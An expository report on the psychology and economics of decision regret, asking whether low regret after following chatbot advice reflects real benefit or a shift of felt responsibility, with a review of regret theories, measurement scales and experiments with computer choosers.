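# Delegating decisions to AI to avoid responsibility and regret

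## Regret, blame and the question raised by AI advice

People often let someone else make a choice for them, or take advice on it, partly so that they will blame themselves less if it goes badly. Economists and psychologists have studied regret since the early 1980s. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, reviewed the first 25 years of that research and listed transferring responsibility to an adviser among the ways people protect themselves from regret. Their examples of advisers were investment advisers, marriage counsellors and partners. People now also ask chatbots for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, included career advice and relationship advice among the preset answers to a question about what people mainly use chatbots for.

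Suppose an engineer in Lisbon is offered a job in Toronto. She tells a chatbot about the salary, her partner's work and her father's health. The chatbot recommends that she go, and she goes. A year later a friend asks whether she regrets it, and she says no.

Her answer can be read in two ways. On the benefit reading, the advice was good and left her better off than she would have been without it. On the responsibility reading, whether Toronto turned out well or badly, she no longer sees the outcome as her own doing, so it doesn't hurt the way her own mistake would. A responsibility shift is a drop in how responsible a person feels for a choice because someone or something else took part in it.

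Both readings can be true of the same person, and both can be false. If the engineer had already decided to go to Toronto, the advice changed nothing, so even if she is happy there, the chatbot isn't the reason. Benefit here means that the advice left her better off than she would have been without it, not counting any relief at not being responsible.

### Regret and its neighbours

Regret is the painful thought that one would be better off if one had decided differently, usually with some self-blame. It involves comparing what happened with the forgone outcome, which is what the person would have got from the option not taken. The engineer can only imagine her forgone outcome, the year in Lisbon. Economists have built a formal theory of choice on this comparison.

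Disappointment is the painful thought that an outcome is worse than hoped, whoever caused it. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth and the child feels disappointment while the parents feel regret. One person can also feel both about the same event. If the Toronto firm closes the engineer's team after six months, she is disappointed about the firm's bad year and regrets not having stayed at home. The two feelings also tend to lead to different behaviour. In an earlier study of dissatisfied customers by Zeelenberg and Pieters, regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining.

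Researchers disagree about how closely regret depends on responsibility, which is why the definition above says "usually". Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people cannot regret an outcome they had no part in. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, tested the opposite view in two vignette experiments, in which participants read about a situation and say how they, or the person in it, would feel or act. Each experiment had 336 participants, who read about a woman making a decision about her job. She either chose freely or was forced by circumstances to go against her own wishes. Participants expected her to feel strong regret over the forced choice whether it turned out well or badly, but over the free choice only if it turned out badly. How responsible she seemed did not affect how much regret they expected.

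If that is right, the responsibility reading is incomplete, since people can regret an outcome without feeling responsible for it. But these participants were imagining another person's feelings, and the woman in the story had to give up the option she wanted, which few people who follow a chatbot's advice have to do. The finding does show that feeling little responsibility is different from feeling little regret, so researchers have to measure them separately.

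Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice they are considering turns out badly. The engineer might picture herself alone in Toronto in February, furious at having left. Experiments suggest that people hand over choices partly to avoid such feelings. But people can mispredict how much regret they will feel. Innovations Report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*, a press summary of work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, describes subway riders who expected more regret and self-blame after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin. Riders who had actually missed a train reported equally little regret whether the miss was narrow or wide. They blamed things like badly posted subway maps. So people can blame a bad outcome on something outside themselves even without an adviser, and an adviser gives them one more thing to blame.

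Felt responsibility is how far a person sees an outcome as their own doing. Self-blame adds self-reproach. Blame is the responsibility other people assign for a bad outcome. The engineer may feel at peace about Toronto while her brother blames her for leaving their father. "The chatbot told me to" might satisfy her but not him, or him but not her. How responsible she feels also matters to other people. In *The psychology of volition*, Frith (2013) argues that the sense of responsibility has a critical role in holding social groups together.

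### Handing over a choice and following advice

Delegating means letting another person or a machine make the choice, while following advice means making the final choice oneself, on their recommendation. The engineer followed advice, because she signed the contract herself and could have ignored the chatbot and stayed in Lisbon. She would have delegated if she had given an AI agent authority to accept or decline job offers in her name.

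Conversations with chatbots about jobs, health or relationships mostly end in advice, because the user still has to act. Many of the experiments that bear on regret and responsibility study delegation, in which another participant or a computer makes the whole choice. Their results can't be assumed to apply to advice, because people who make the final decision can more easily blame themselves ("I didn't have to listen") than people who had no final say.

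Advice can still shift some responsibility to the adviser. Zeelenberg and Pieters illustrate this transfer with the phrase "I did exactly what you told me to", which is what someone who followed advice would say. The distinction between advice and delegation also blurs in practice. A user who accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons formally makes the choice, but may feel much as if the machine had made it.

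### How researchers measure regret

The simplest way to measure regret is to ask people about it. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis*, a Korean study, used one statement, "I regret the choice that was made". It counted patients who agreed or strongly agreed as having regret and everyone else, including those who neither agreed nor disagreed, as having none.

A single question can mismeasure regret because people use the word loosely. In *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, Marcatto and Ferrante (2008) gave Italian students one of two stories about missing an important work meeting, caused either by the student's own decision or by events outside the student's control. Some students then answered a single question, either "How much regret do you feel?" or the same question about disappointment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students gave high regret ratings whichever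 story they had read. Even when events were entirely to blame, regret averaged 5.14, compared with 4.54 for disappointment. The study was in Italian, and English speakers may use the equivalent words somewhat differently.

Marcatto and Ferrante's own seven-item scale did distinguish between the stories. Its regret score averaged 5.39 when the student's decision was the cause and 2.90 when events were. The score is the mean of two items, "I wish I had made a different choice" and "I feel responsible for what happened to me". Including responsibility helps to separate regret from disappointment, but it makes the score awkward for judging the effect of advice, because the score partly measures how responsible a person feels. Suppose the engineer wishes she had stayed in Lisbon and rates the first item 7. If she feels fully responsible and rates the second item 7, her regret score is 7. If she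 thinks the chatbot was entirely responsible and rates the second item 1, her score is 4, even though her wish is just as strong.

*The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) later measured the two parts separately, with five items about feeling, such as "I feel like kicking myself", and five about the thought behind it, such as "I would have been better off had I decided differently". 180 American students completed the scale just after writing about something they regretted. Scores on the two halves were correlated (0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a model that treated them as separate fitted the answers much better than one that combined them. This design is more useful for studying AI advice because a user who scores low on self-reproach but high on "better off had I decided differently" looks like a case of responsibility shift, while a user who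 scores low on both at least believes that the choice was no worse than the alternative.

Most medical research instead uses the Decision Regret Scale, in which respondents rate five statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested it on four groups of patients who faced different health decisions. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* calls it the most widely used instrument for measuring regret after healthcare decisions. In *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022) tried the scale on Italian students and everyday choices, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house. They also calculated each item's loading, which measures how closely the answers to that item follow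 whatever the five items have in common.

| Item | What it asks about | Loading in Diotaiuti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Quality of the choice | 0.78 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Regret | 0.66 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Willingness to repeat the choice | 0.75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Harm | 0.55 |
| The decision was a wise one | Quality of the choice | 0.76 |

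To calculate the score, the researcher reverses the answers on regret and harm, takes the mean of all five answers on the 1-to-5 scale, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25. Scores range from 0 (no regret) to 100. If the engineer gives the second most favourable answer to every item, she scores 25.

Only one of the five items mentions regret. The two items with the highest loadings measure whether respondents think the choice was good, so the total reflects that judgment more than how much the choice hurts. The item on harm comes closest to measuring how things turned out, but it has the lowest loading and doesn't cover the forgone outcome. For example, the engineer could truthfully deny that Toronto did her a lot of harm even if Lisbon would have been much better.

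Scores on the items can also differ. *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?* reported each item separately for 136 patients who had received injections for a voice problem. The regret item averaged 6.6 out of 100, and the item on making the same choice again averaged 15.1. At least some of these patients were therefore more willing to say they would not make the same choice again than to say they regretted it.

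The items also don't specify who made the choice. "The choice that was made" and "the decision was a wise one" could refer to a decision by the patient, a surgeon or a piece of software, and only the item about choosing again implies that the respondent decided. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found thirteen studies that used this flexibility to give the five items to patients' relatives, although researchers had validated the scale only in patients. The instructions can specify who decided. For example, the version in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of standard research measures, has respondents think about "the decision you made". This wording is a problem for research on AI advice because it presents the decision as the respondent's own, and how far the respondent sees it that way is part of what a researcher would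 want to find out. The terms of use in Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* allow no change to the items beyond naming the particular condition or decision, so anyone who wants to measure felt responsibility has to ask about it alongside the scale.

In the validation study by Brehaut and colleagues, regret scores correlated at between −0.40 and −0.60 with patients' satisfaction with the decision, but at only −0.25 to −0.27 with their overall quality of life, which means that regret and quality of life shared about 7% of their variation. This weak correlation is a reason not to treat a regret score as a measure of how someone's life is going. It isn't a fault in the scale, since a seriously ill patient can benefit from a good decision and still have a poor quality of life.

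Low regret scores are also normal. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average was 11.7 out of 100, and 43% of patients scored zero. If a thousand people who took a chatbot's career advice averaged 12, their score would be close to that of ordinary primary care patients. Learning anything about the advice would require the scores of similar people who decided without it.

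### Why low regret looks like success

The measure is appealing because its five statements take only a minute or two to answer, so a company could send them to millions of users. It also collects answers after the outcome, unlike most feedback on chatbots. The questionnaire in *Tailored to you* covers whether the chatbot was useful and competent, and whether the user would act on the advice it gave that day. The engineer could have answered all of that before she booked a flight. By the time she answers questions about regret, she has lived in Toronto for a year and knows things about the choice that neither she nor the chatbot knew when she made it.

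Medical researchers already use regret in a similar way. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* treats it as a proxy for the quality of the decision-making process. Asking about regret does have a drawback. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) describes a study of breast cancer surgery in which the questions about regret caused a patient to feel it. But this drawback is small compared with the difficulty of measuring benefit directly, which would require comparing people who got the advice with similar people who didn't, and following both groups until the outcome of the choice was clear. In the engineer's case, that takes at least a year.

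## What theories of regret predict when someone else chooses

Economists developed the first formal theories of regret to explain why people's choices about money depart from the standard model, in which a person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that money alone doesn't fully describe what someone gets out of a decision. People also feel a sense of loss when they learn that another option would have paid more, and they may accept a lower return to avoid that feeling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. Psychologists later added other causes of regret, and each suggests another possible reason for a low regret score after AI advice.

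### Regret theory

Regret theory starts from what Loomes and Sugden called choiceless utility, the value an outcome would have for someone who got it without having chosen it. Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, quote their examples, in which natural forces or a dictatorial government impose the outcome. A gain in choiceless utility is roughly what benefit means here. The theory then subtracts something for regret. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, use a version by the economist John Quiggin:

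adjusted value = V(outcome) − f(V(best available outcome) − V(outcome))

V is choiceless utility, and f converts the gap between the best available outcome and the actual one into an amount of pain, which is zero when there is no gap and grows as the gap widens. The 1982 theories compared only two options and also counted rejoicing, the pleasure of finding that the rejected option would have been worse.

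Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Toronto turned out to be worth 4 to the engineer and staying in Lisbon would have been worth 8. If f halves the gap, regret lowers Toronto's value to her by 2, from 4 to 2.

This calculation doesn't depend on who chose. If the chatbot recommended Toronto, Toronto is still worth 4 and Lisbon 8, and she could still have stayed. The theory therefore predicts the same regret as if she had decided alone.

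Handing over the whole choice changes which options the person turned down. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of a football captain with a penalty to take. He can kick it himself or leave it to a teammate, and each would score half the time. If the captain kicks and the goalkeeper saves it, he knows he would have scored by kicking the other way, so his regret is 1, the full value of a goal. If the teammate fails to score, the captain can only regret giving up his own even chance of scoring, so his regret is ½. Delegating therefore cuts his expected regret from ½ to ¼ without changing the team's chance of scoring. Battigalli and colleagues add that one could extend the example so that the captain hands the kick to a worse player.

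Now suppose the captain takes the kick himself and aims left, as a coach told him to. If the goalkeeper saves it, the captain's regret is 1 again, because he could have ignored the coach and scored on the right. As long as people learn what their other options would have brought, regret theory allows delegation, but not advice, to reduce regret without improving the outcome. If chatbot users do feel less regret about equally bad outcomes, something other than regret theory has to explain it.

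### Self-blame and unusual ways of deciding

In *Regret in Decision Making*, Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) proposed decision justification theory to reconcile seemingly conflicting findings. The theory divides regret into a part that comes from comparing the outcome with its alternatives, as in regret theory, and a part that is self-blame for choosing poorly. As Matarazzo and colleagues describe it, a person can feel either part without the other. If the engineer took the Toronto job based on one late-night exchange with a chatbot, without asking her partner, she may blame herself for that even if Toronto turns out wonderfully. If she spent two months deciding and Toronto goes badly, she may wish she had stayed but still think she decided as well as anyone could have.

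Advice from an AI can reduce self-blame if the person thinks that asking one is a careful way to decide, because having asked first helps justify the choice. If they think it is careless, they may blame themselves more for letting a chatbot decide. Their view probably varies with the decision. Someone might think it diligent to consult a chatbot about a mortgage but be ashamed of consulting one about a divorce.

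The evidence that justification reduces regret is mixed. Matarazzo and colleagues cite several studies in which people regretted a bad outcome less if they had decided carefully. But in their own two vignette experiments, regret didn't depend on how justifiable the decision seemed.

Norm theory suggests why a common way of deciding might bring less regret, even if it isn't careful. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that people judge an event after it happens by comparing it with alternatives that come easily to mind. If someone did something unusual just before a misfortune, people can easily imagine them doing the usual thing instead, and the misfortune hurts more. In an earlier experiment they describe, people read about a man who died in a car crash on his way home, then completed the thought "If only...". The man had taken an unusual route in one version and left work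 at an unusual time in the other. Over 80% of the completions that mentioned the route or the time changed whichever was unusual back to normal.

Kahneman and Miller also asked 138 people about two drivers. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr Smith often does. Each picked up a hitch-hiker who robbed him. 88% expected Mr Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected other people to criticise Mr Smith more. Kahneman and Miller concluded that regret isn't simply internalised blame from other people.

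Later replications found the same pattern. However, the original respondents were predicting someone else's feelings. They also saw both drivers side by side and had to pick one, so the 88% measures how many people expected a difference, not how large they thought it was.

In *The Influence of Anticipating Regret and Responsibility on Purchase Decisions*, Simonson (1992) applied norm theory to shopping. He asked students to imagine buying a wedding present either in the July sale or in August, when the sale might be better. He treated buying now as the default, because waiting is a deliberate gamble. Students who first considered how they would feel if they chose wrongly were more likely to buy in July. In another task, imagining a wrong choice in a similar way made students more likely to choose a well-known brand over a cheaper, obscure one. If following an AI's recommendation becomes a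 default, like buying a famous brand, people may follow it to avoid regret, whatever its quality.

### A formula for illustration

A simple formula can combine these ideas:

reported regret = responsibility share × perceived gap to the forgone outcome + self-blame for how one decided

The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated it from data. The gap comes from regret theory and the self-blame from decision justification theory. Norm theory suggests that self-blame is larger when the way of deciding was unusual. This report adds the responsibility share, which runs from 0 (not my doing at all) to 1 (entirely my doing). Comerford and Lades use a similar model. In it, the satisfaction or discomfort of being responsible for an outcome equals how good or bad the person feels about being responsible, multiplied by how responsible they feel, so the result is zero if either is zero.

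Suppose the engineer also had offers from Dublin and Houston. Lisbon would have been worth 8 to her, Dublin 6, Toronto 4 and Houston 2. If she had chosen for herself, she would have picked Toronto, felt 0.9 responsible and attributed the remaining 0.1 to luck. Her self-blame for how she decided is zero in every case, and she knows what each place would have been worth.

| How she decided | Where she goes | Value | Gap to Lisbon | Responsibility share | Reported regret |
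|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Toronto | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| With a helpful adviser | Dublin | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| With an adviser who changes nothing | Toronto | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| With a harmful adviser | Houston | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

All three advisers halve her regret, so someone who saw only the last column would rate them equally. But only one leaves her better off, and the harmful one leaves her with half the value of what she would have chosen alone.

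The responsibility share doesn't have to fall very far to hide harm. In Houston, with a gap of 6, her regret is lower than after choosing alone whenever her share is below 0.6. If an adviser cuts her share to 0.45, even the worst outcome on the scale, worth 0, gives a regret of 8 × 0.45 = 3.6, the same as she would have reported after choosing alone.

The amount of regret doesn't prove whether advice helped or harmed, and helpful advice can also be misjudged. If the engineer follows the helpful adviser's recommendation and goes to Dublin, but blaming herself for relying on a chatbot adds 1.8 to her regret, her total is 3.6 and the advice looks useless.

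These predictions depend heavily on multiplying the gap by the share of responsibility, and that step is open to dispute. Matarazzo and colleagues found strong regret over forced choices that turned out well, but the formula predicts almost none, because the person has little responsibility and there is no gap. If they are right that regret doesn't depend on responsibility, the share can be set at 1 for everyone. Apart from self-blame, regret would then follow the perceived gap and be a much better guide to benefit.

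Simonson's results pose another problem for the formula. His participants associated a bad choice of a cheap, obscure brand with more responsibility but less regret than a bad choice of an expensive, famous one. The formula can fit this if overpaying for the famous brand felt like a bigger loss. But it can fit almost any regret score if the gap and the share are free to vary, so testing it requires measuring each one separately.

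### Two other ways regret can fall without benefit

People often never learn what the option they didn't take would have brought. Bell extended his theory to such cases in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983). In a model by Battigalli and colleagues, a person who doesn't learn the other outcome regrets the gap they expect between it and the outcome they got, given what they believe.

One of their examples is a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Someone who takes the gamble feels a regret of 1 whenever it fails, which averages 0.4. Someone who takes the sure payoff and never learns how the gamble would have turned out compares 1 with the gamble's average payoff of 1.2, and feels a regret of 0.2. An adviser who steers people from the gamble to the sure payoff therefore halves their average regret and lowers their average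 payoff by a sixth. This calculation doesn't involve the responsibility share. If people who took the sure payoff always learned how the gamble would have turned out, they would feel a regret of 1 in 60% of cases, or 0.6 on average.

People seem to seek out this protection for themselves. In *The use of crying over spilled milk*, Zeelenberg (1999) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues offered participants two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. When they would also learn the safer gamble's result regardless of their choice, most chose the safer one, and so did not find out the result of the gamble they had turned down. When they would learn the riskier gamble's result regardless, more of them chose the riskier one.

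Not knowing doesn't always protect people from regret, though. Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede found that people may feel less regret when they can see the forgone alternatives than when these stay uncertain (Sanchez, 2022, *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*). One possible reason is that people overestimate what they missed. The engineer can imagine the sunshine of a year in Lisbon and leave out the office politics. The formula uses the gap she perceives, which the adviser can also influence. If the chatbot convinced her that her career in Lisbon was going nowhere, she may see no gap, whether or not the chatbot was right.

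Regret can also fall because following AI becomes normal, even if the advice gets no better. If hardly anyone asks a chatbot about a job offer, the engineer can easily imagine having decided in the usual way, and she may blame herself for not doing so. Suppose this self-blame raises her regret from 1.8 to 3.6 in the case where the advice changed nothing. Ten years later, when everyone asks a chatbot, an engineer in the same position no longer blames herself and reports 1.8.

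The change would also affect people who don't use AI. Once asking a chatbot is normal, someone who decides alone and ends up unhappy can easily think "if only I had asked", so their regret should rise. A survey comparing users with non-users would then show a growing advantage for AI advice even if its quality never changed. Researchers have begun to test whether such norms affect how people feel after AI advice fails.

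### Measurements that separate the explanations

Each explanation for low regret predicts a different pattern in other measurements. The table compares people who followed advice with similar people who chose alone. Each row covers one cause acting alone, except the row that combines a responsibility shift with harm.

| Why regret is low | Outcomes | Disappointment | Felt responsibility | Regret after learning the forgone outcome |
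|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice led to a better outcome | Better | Lower | Same | Still low |
| Responsibility shifted to the adviser | Same | Same | Lower | Still low |
| Responsibility shifted and the advice did harm | Worse | Higher | Much lower | Still low |
| The user didn't know the forgone outcome | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| Following AI has become normal | Same | Same | Same or lower | Still low |

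The outcomes column is the most important because it is the only one that measures benefit directly. To fill it in, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the advice or to join a control group. In the worked example, outcomes would average 4 in the control group, 6 with the helpful adviser, 4 with the adviser who changes nothing and 2 with the harmful one.

Such a trial only gives averages. If the same chatbot sent half of its users to Dublin and half to Houston, their outcomes would average 4, the same as the control group's, and with the shares in the table each user would report a regret of 1.8. The trial would find no effect, although half the users had gained and half had lost. It is also hard to keep a control group away from other chatbots for a year.

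Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Salary is easy to record but leaves out the engineer's partner and her father. Comerford and Lades suggest ratings of well-being, such as life satisfaction, because ratings can exclude feelings about being responsible, while choices can't. But ratings exclude those feelings less completely when the person really did make the decision. If the engineer is more satisfied with her life because she no longer blames herself for Toronto, the shift in responsibility will be recorded as a better outcome.

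Ratings of disappointment and responsibility are much easier to collect, since they need only a few more questions. Disappointment should stay high if the adviser has merely taken over the responsibility. Low regret with high disappointment and low felt responsibility would therefore suggest that responsibility had shifted to the adviser.

But disappointment depends on what people hoped for. A chatbot that oversells Toronto will disappoint its users more than one that warns them about the winters, even if they all have the same year there. Zeelenberg also notes that people typically don't feel responsible for outcomes that disappoint them, so a shift in responsibility might turn some regret into disappointment and make the outcome seem to have got worse. A low rating of felt responsibility doesn't rule out a benefit from the advice. If the engineer went to Dublin on good advice and felt only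 0.45 responsible, she would have benefited from the advice while feeling little responsibility for the choice, and her regret would be 0.9.

Researchers can test whether ignorance keeps regret low by telling a random half of the participants what they would have got from the option they turned down. If those participants report more regret than the rest, ignorance was keeping regret low. If they report less, as Feiler and Müller-Trede's work suggests they might, they had probably imagined that the rejected option was better than it was. Neither result shows whether the advice was better than what they would have chosen without it.

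Disclosure is also impossible for many decisions. Battigalli and colleagues contrast an investor who stays out of the stock market with someone who stays home from a casino. The investor can look up how the shares did, because his money would barely have changed their price. The person who stayed home can never know how a bet they didn't place would have turned out. The engineer's year in Lisbon is more like the bet, because she might learn what her old job would have paid, but not how the year would have gone if she had kept it.

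The remaining method is to hold the outcome fixed and randomly vary who is said to have chosen it. Any difference in regret must then come from beliefs about who chose. If people with a gap of 4 report regret of 3.6 when told they chose and 1.8 when told a computer did, and self-blame is zero, the formula implies that the computer halved their responsibility share. This method shows how strong a responsibility shift can be, but not whether any real advice was good, because the researcher sets the outcome in advance. It is also hard to use with important decisions, because people like the engineer, who remembers signing the contract, could not be persuaded that someone else made the choice.

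Researchers often study regret using imaginary people or small stakes. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan ran five experiments for *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*. They described people with identical gains or losses, some from their own choice and others from an arbitrary outside process. They found no effect of who had chosen, but other researchers soon disputed this result.

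## Experiments that measure regret when another person or a computer chose

Connolly and colleagues asked participants to imagine students registering for a compulsory university course that had several sections with different teachers. In one version, the students researched the sections, asked around and could then switch. In the other, a computer reassigned them. All the students ended up in section B, which was moderately good, but some had started in the better section A, some in the worse section C, and others in B.

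Participants then rated how happy each student would be with his section, from −5 (very unhappy) to +5 (very happy). They expected the students who had moved down from A to be the least happy and those who had moved up from C to be the happiest. Their ratings did not differ significantly between students who had made the switch themselves and students the computer had switched. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people react much more to the change itself than to having chosen it.

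*Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead, 1998) objected that happiness and regret are different. A student may be equally unhappy with a mediocre class whoever chose it, but regret the choice only if he made it himself. One of the five experiments asked about regret, but only in a comparison between two students. Alan had moved from class A to a worse class, B, while Bob had always been in B. Participants thought Alan felt more regret than Bob, both when Alan had switched himself and when the computer had moved him. Nobody compared Alan's regret in those two cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether he regretted his own switch more than the computer's.

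### Measuring regret directly

Zeelenberg and colleagues gave the same story to Dutch students and asked separately about responsibility, regret, disappointment and happiness. In their first experiment, 60 students each rated three characters who had started in different sections. In the second, 80 students each read about only one character, so contrasts between characters could not influence their ratings. The table gives the average ratings for the character who started in section A and lost his place there.

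| Rating | First experiment, computer moved him | First experiment, he chose | Second experiment, computer moved him | Second experiment, he chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (1 to 9) | 2.50 | 6.50 | 1.80 | 7.10 |
| Regret (1 to 9) | 3.53 | 7.23 | 2.95 | 7.70 |
| Disappointment (1 to 9) | 7.43 | 6.10 | 7.30 | 6.15 |
| Happiness (−5 to +5) | −3.50 | −2.97 | −2.80 | −2.40 |

Participants expected far less regret when the computer had decided. Across the second experiment, the difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The differences in happiness were small and not significant, so Zeelenberg and colleagues reproduced the original result and also showed why it was misleading.

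The happiness row is worrying for anyone hoping to judge advice by regret. Having the computer choose removed most of the regret participants expected the student to feel, but they didn't think he would be any happier with his class. Their happiness ratings followed disappointment instead. With the other ratings held constant, happiness correlated at −0.62 with disappointment in the first experiment and −0.47 in the second, but at only −0.04 and −0.03 with regret. This evidence suggests that the engineer could have almost no regret about Toronto and still be as unhappy there as someone who regretted it bitterly.

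Disappointment also rose by more than a point when the computer decided, although the class was the same. This fits the possibility that shifting responsibility turns some regret into disappointment.

A shift from regret to disappointment could also affect what people do next. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) describes a study in which people recalled an occasion of intense regret or intense disappointment and rated the experience on scales from 1 to 9. The tendency to correct one's mistake averaged 6.80 for regret and 4.89 for disappointment, while powerlessness averaged 5.84 and 7.08. An engineer in Toronto who feels disappointment rather than regret may therefore be slower to ask for her old job back.

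The 1998 ratings also provide a rough test of the idea that regret equals the gap to the forgone outcome multiplied by the share of responsibility. The gap between sections A and B is the same whoever chose, so regret should fall in proportion to responsibility. Counting the bottom of each scale as zero, responsibility when the computer chose was 27% of its level when people chose for themselves in the first experiment, and regret was 41%. In the second, the figures were 13% and 29%. In both experiments, regret fell along with responsibility, but by less than predicted. Rating scales are too crude for the exact percentages to mean much, partly because some people avoid the ends of any scale.

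A bigger problem is that the computer took away the student's choice as well as his responsibility for it. A student whom the computer moved out of section A didn't decide to leave, so he has no better decision to wish he had made. Regret theory therefore predicts no regret for him, even if felt responsibility has no effect on regret. The experiment can't separate the effect of having no choice from the effect of not feeling responsible. Only the second could reduce the regret of someone like the engineer, who was free to ignore the advice.

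### How far the two sides agreed

Ordóñez and Connolly (2000), in *Regret and responsibility*, ran two experiments and largely confirmed that people expect more regret from someone who chose. They cautioned that regret can occur even when the person decided nothing, can be unrelated to how people evaluate the outcome, and may depend more on gains or losses from the starting position than on responsibility for them.

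The 1998 data already fit two of these points. Regret stayed well above the minimum of 1 when the computer decided, and it had almost no relationship with happiness. The point about gains and losses is harder to assess. The starting section had a large effect on regret when participants rated three characters side by side, but no reliable effect when they read about only one, even though the effect of who chose remained strong. The starting section may matter more when people have someone to compare with.

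Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead assessed these conclusions in a 2000 rejoinder, *Regret and responsibility resolved?*, and in 2002 Connolly and Zeelenberg together proposed decision justification theory. By then both sides had found that people attribute more regret to someone who chose than to someone who didn't, but they had not settled whether regret requires responsibility. Matarazzo and colleagues later found strong regret over forced choices, which bears on the same question.

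All these participants were predicting how an imaginary student would feel. For some evidence from people's own lives, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec in which people recalled their biggest regrets. Fewer than 5% of the regrets were about outcomes caused by circumstances beyond the person's control, which suggests that people seldom regret things that just happened to them. This is weak evidence about advice, though, because someone who followed a bad recommendation had control, and their regret could be among the other 95%.

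### Gambling tasks with a computer chooser

Neuroscientists study regret with a gambling task in which participants lose points themselves. In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues had 15 volunteers play 192 rounds in a brain scanner. A round went like this:

1. Two wheels appeared on a screen. Each had two coloured sectors, marked with a gain or loss of 50 or 200 points, and the size of each sector showed its probability.
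2. The player pressed a button to pick a wheel, and a green square marked the choice.
3. An arrow spun for four seconds and stopped on the result.
4. In half the rounds an arrow also spun on the other wheel, so the player saw what it would have paid.

In half the rounds, the computer picked the wheel. Players knew that it chose at random, and they only had to press the button on the side it had marked. The points still counted towards their pay, which they expected to be between nothing and £10 on top of a £20 fee.

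Coricelli and colleagues defined the amount of regret as the difference between the two wheels' results. A player who won 50 points and saw the other wheel stop on 200 had a regret of 150. If the other wheel stopped on −200, the same win brought relief. In a practice session, players rated their results from "very bad" to "very good", and their ratings for winning or losing 50 points depended strongly on the other wheel's result. During the experiment itself, players increasingly avoided choices that could lead to large regrets.

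Players' hearts beat faster when they chose for themselves than when the computer chose. The ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to reward, reacted differently to wins and losses only in the rounds where players chose. This fits the idea that people care less about results they didn't choose, but the effort of making a decision can also raise the heart rate. Coricelli and colleagues analysed regret only in the rounds where players had chosen, and did not report whether players felt less of it when the computer picked the wheel.

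Some researchers have included a computer's choices to remove the feeling of responsibility, assuming that people don't feel responsible for them. Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues (2009) relied on the same assumption in *Understanding Others' Regret*, which used two scanner studies of 24 people each to test whether watching another player's regret activates the same brain regions as feeling one's own. To isolate regret, they subtracted brain activity in rounds where a computer chose at random from activity in rounds where the player chose. This subtraction works only if the computer's choices cause little or no regret. That may well be true, but the studies can't be evidence for it because they assume it.

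Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Responsibility modulates the neural correlates of regret during the sequential risk-taking task*, compared people's feelings about their own choices with their feelings about a computer's. Participants saw a row of boxes that each held a reward, except for one holding a devil that wiped out everything collected in that round. They opened boxes one at a time and decided when to stop, then saw what they had collected and how many chances they had missed. In some rounds, a computer program opened the boxes and decided when to stop instead.

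Letting the computer play weakened both the pain of losing and the pleasure of having stopped in time. When participants had played themselves, they felt more regret after a loss, and less regret and more relief after a gain.

Average regret is harder to interpret when a computer's effect on regret depends on the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that a computer lowers regret by 2 points after a bad outcome and raises it by 1 point after a good one. If half the outcomes are bad, it lowers average regret by half a point. If only one in five is bad, it raises average regret by 0.4 points. People who use a system mostly for choices that turn out well could therefore feel slightly more regret than if they had chosen for themselves, even if the outcomes were identical. Some of this effect would disappear on a scale that measures regret but not relief.

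Li and colleagues also had participants decide before each round whether they or the computer would play. This is closer to real delegation than a task in which participants have no say in when the computer plays, but it means that rounds weren't randomly assigned. If participants kept the rounds in which they felt lucky and gave the computer the ones they cared less about, part of the difference in regret would come from the kind of round rather than from who played.

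None of these computers gave advice. One moved students between classes, two picked wheels at random and one opened boxes, and the person never had the final say over the result. Only Li and colleagues' participants could influence whether the computer chose. A random pick also has no reasoning behind it to criticize, whereas a chatbot usually explains its recommendation, and the explanation may later look foolish.

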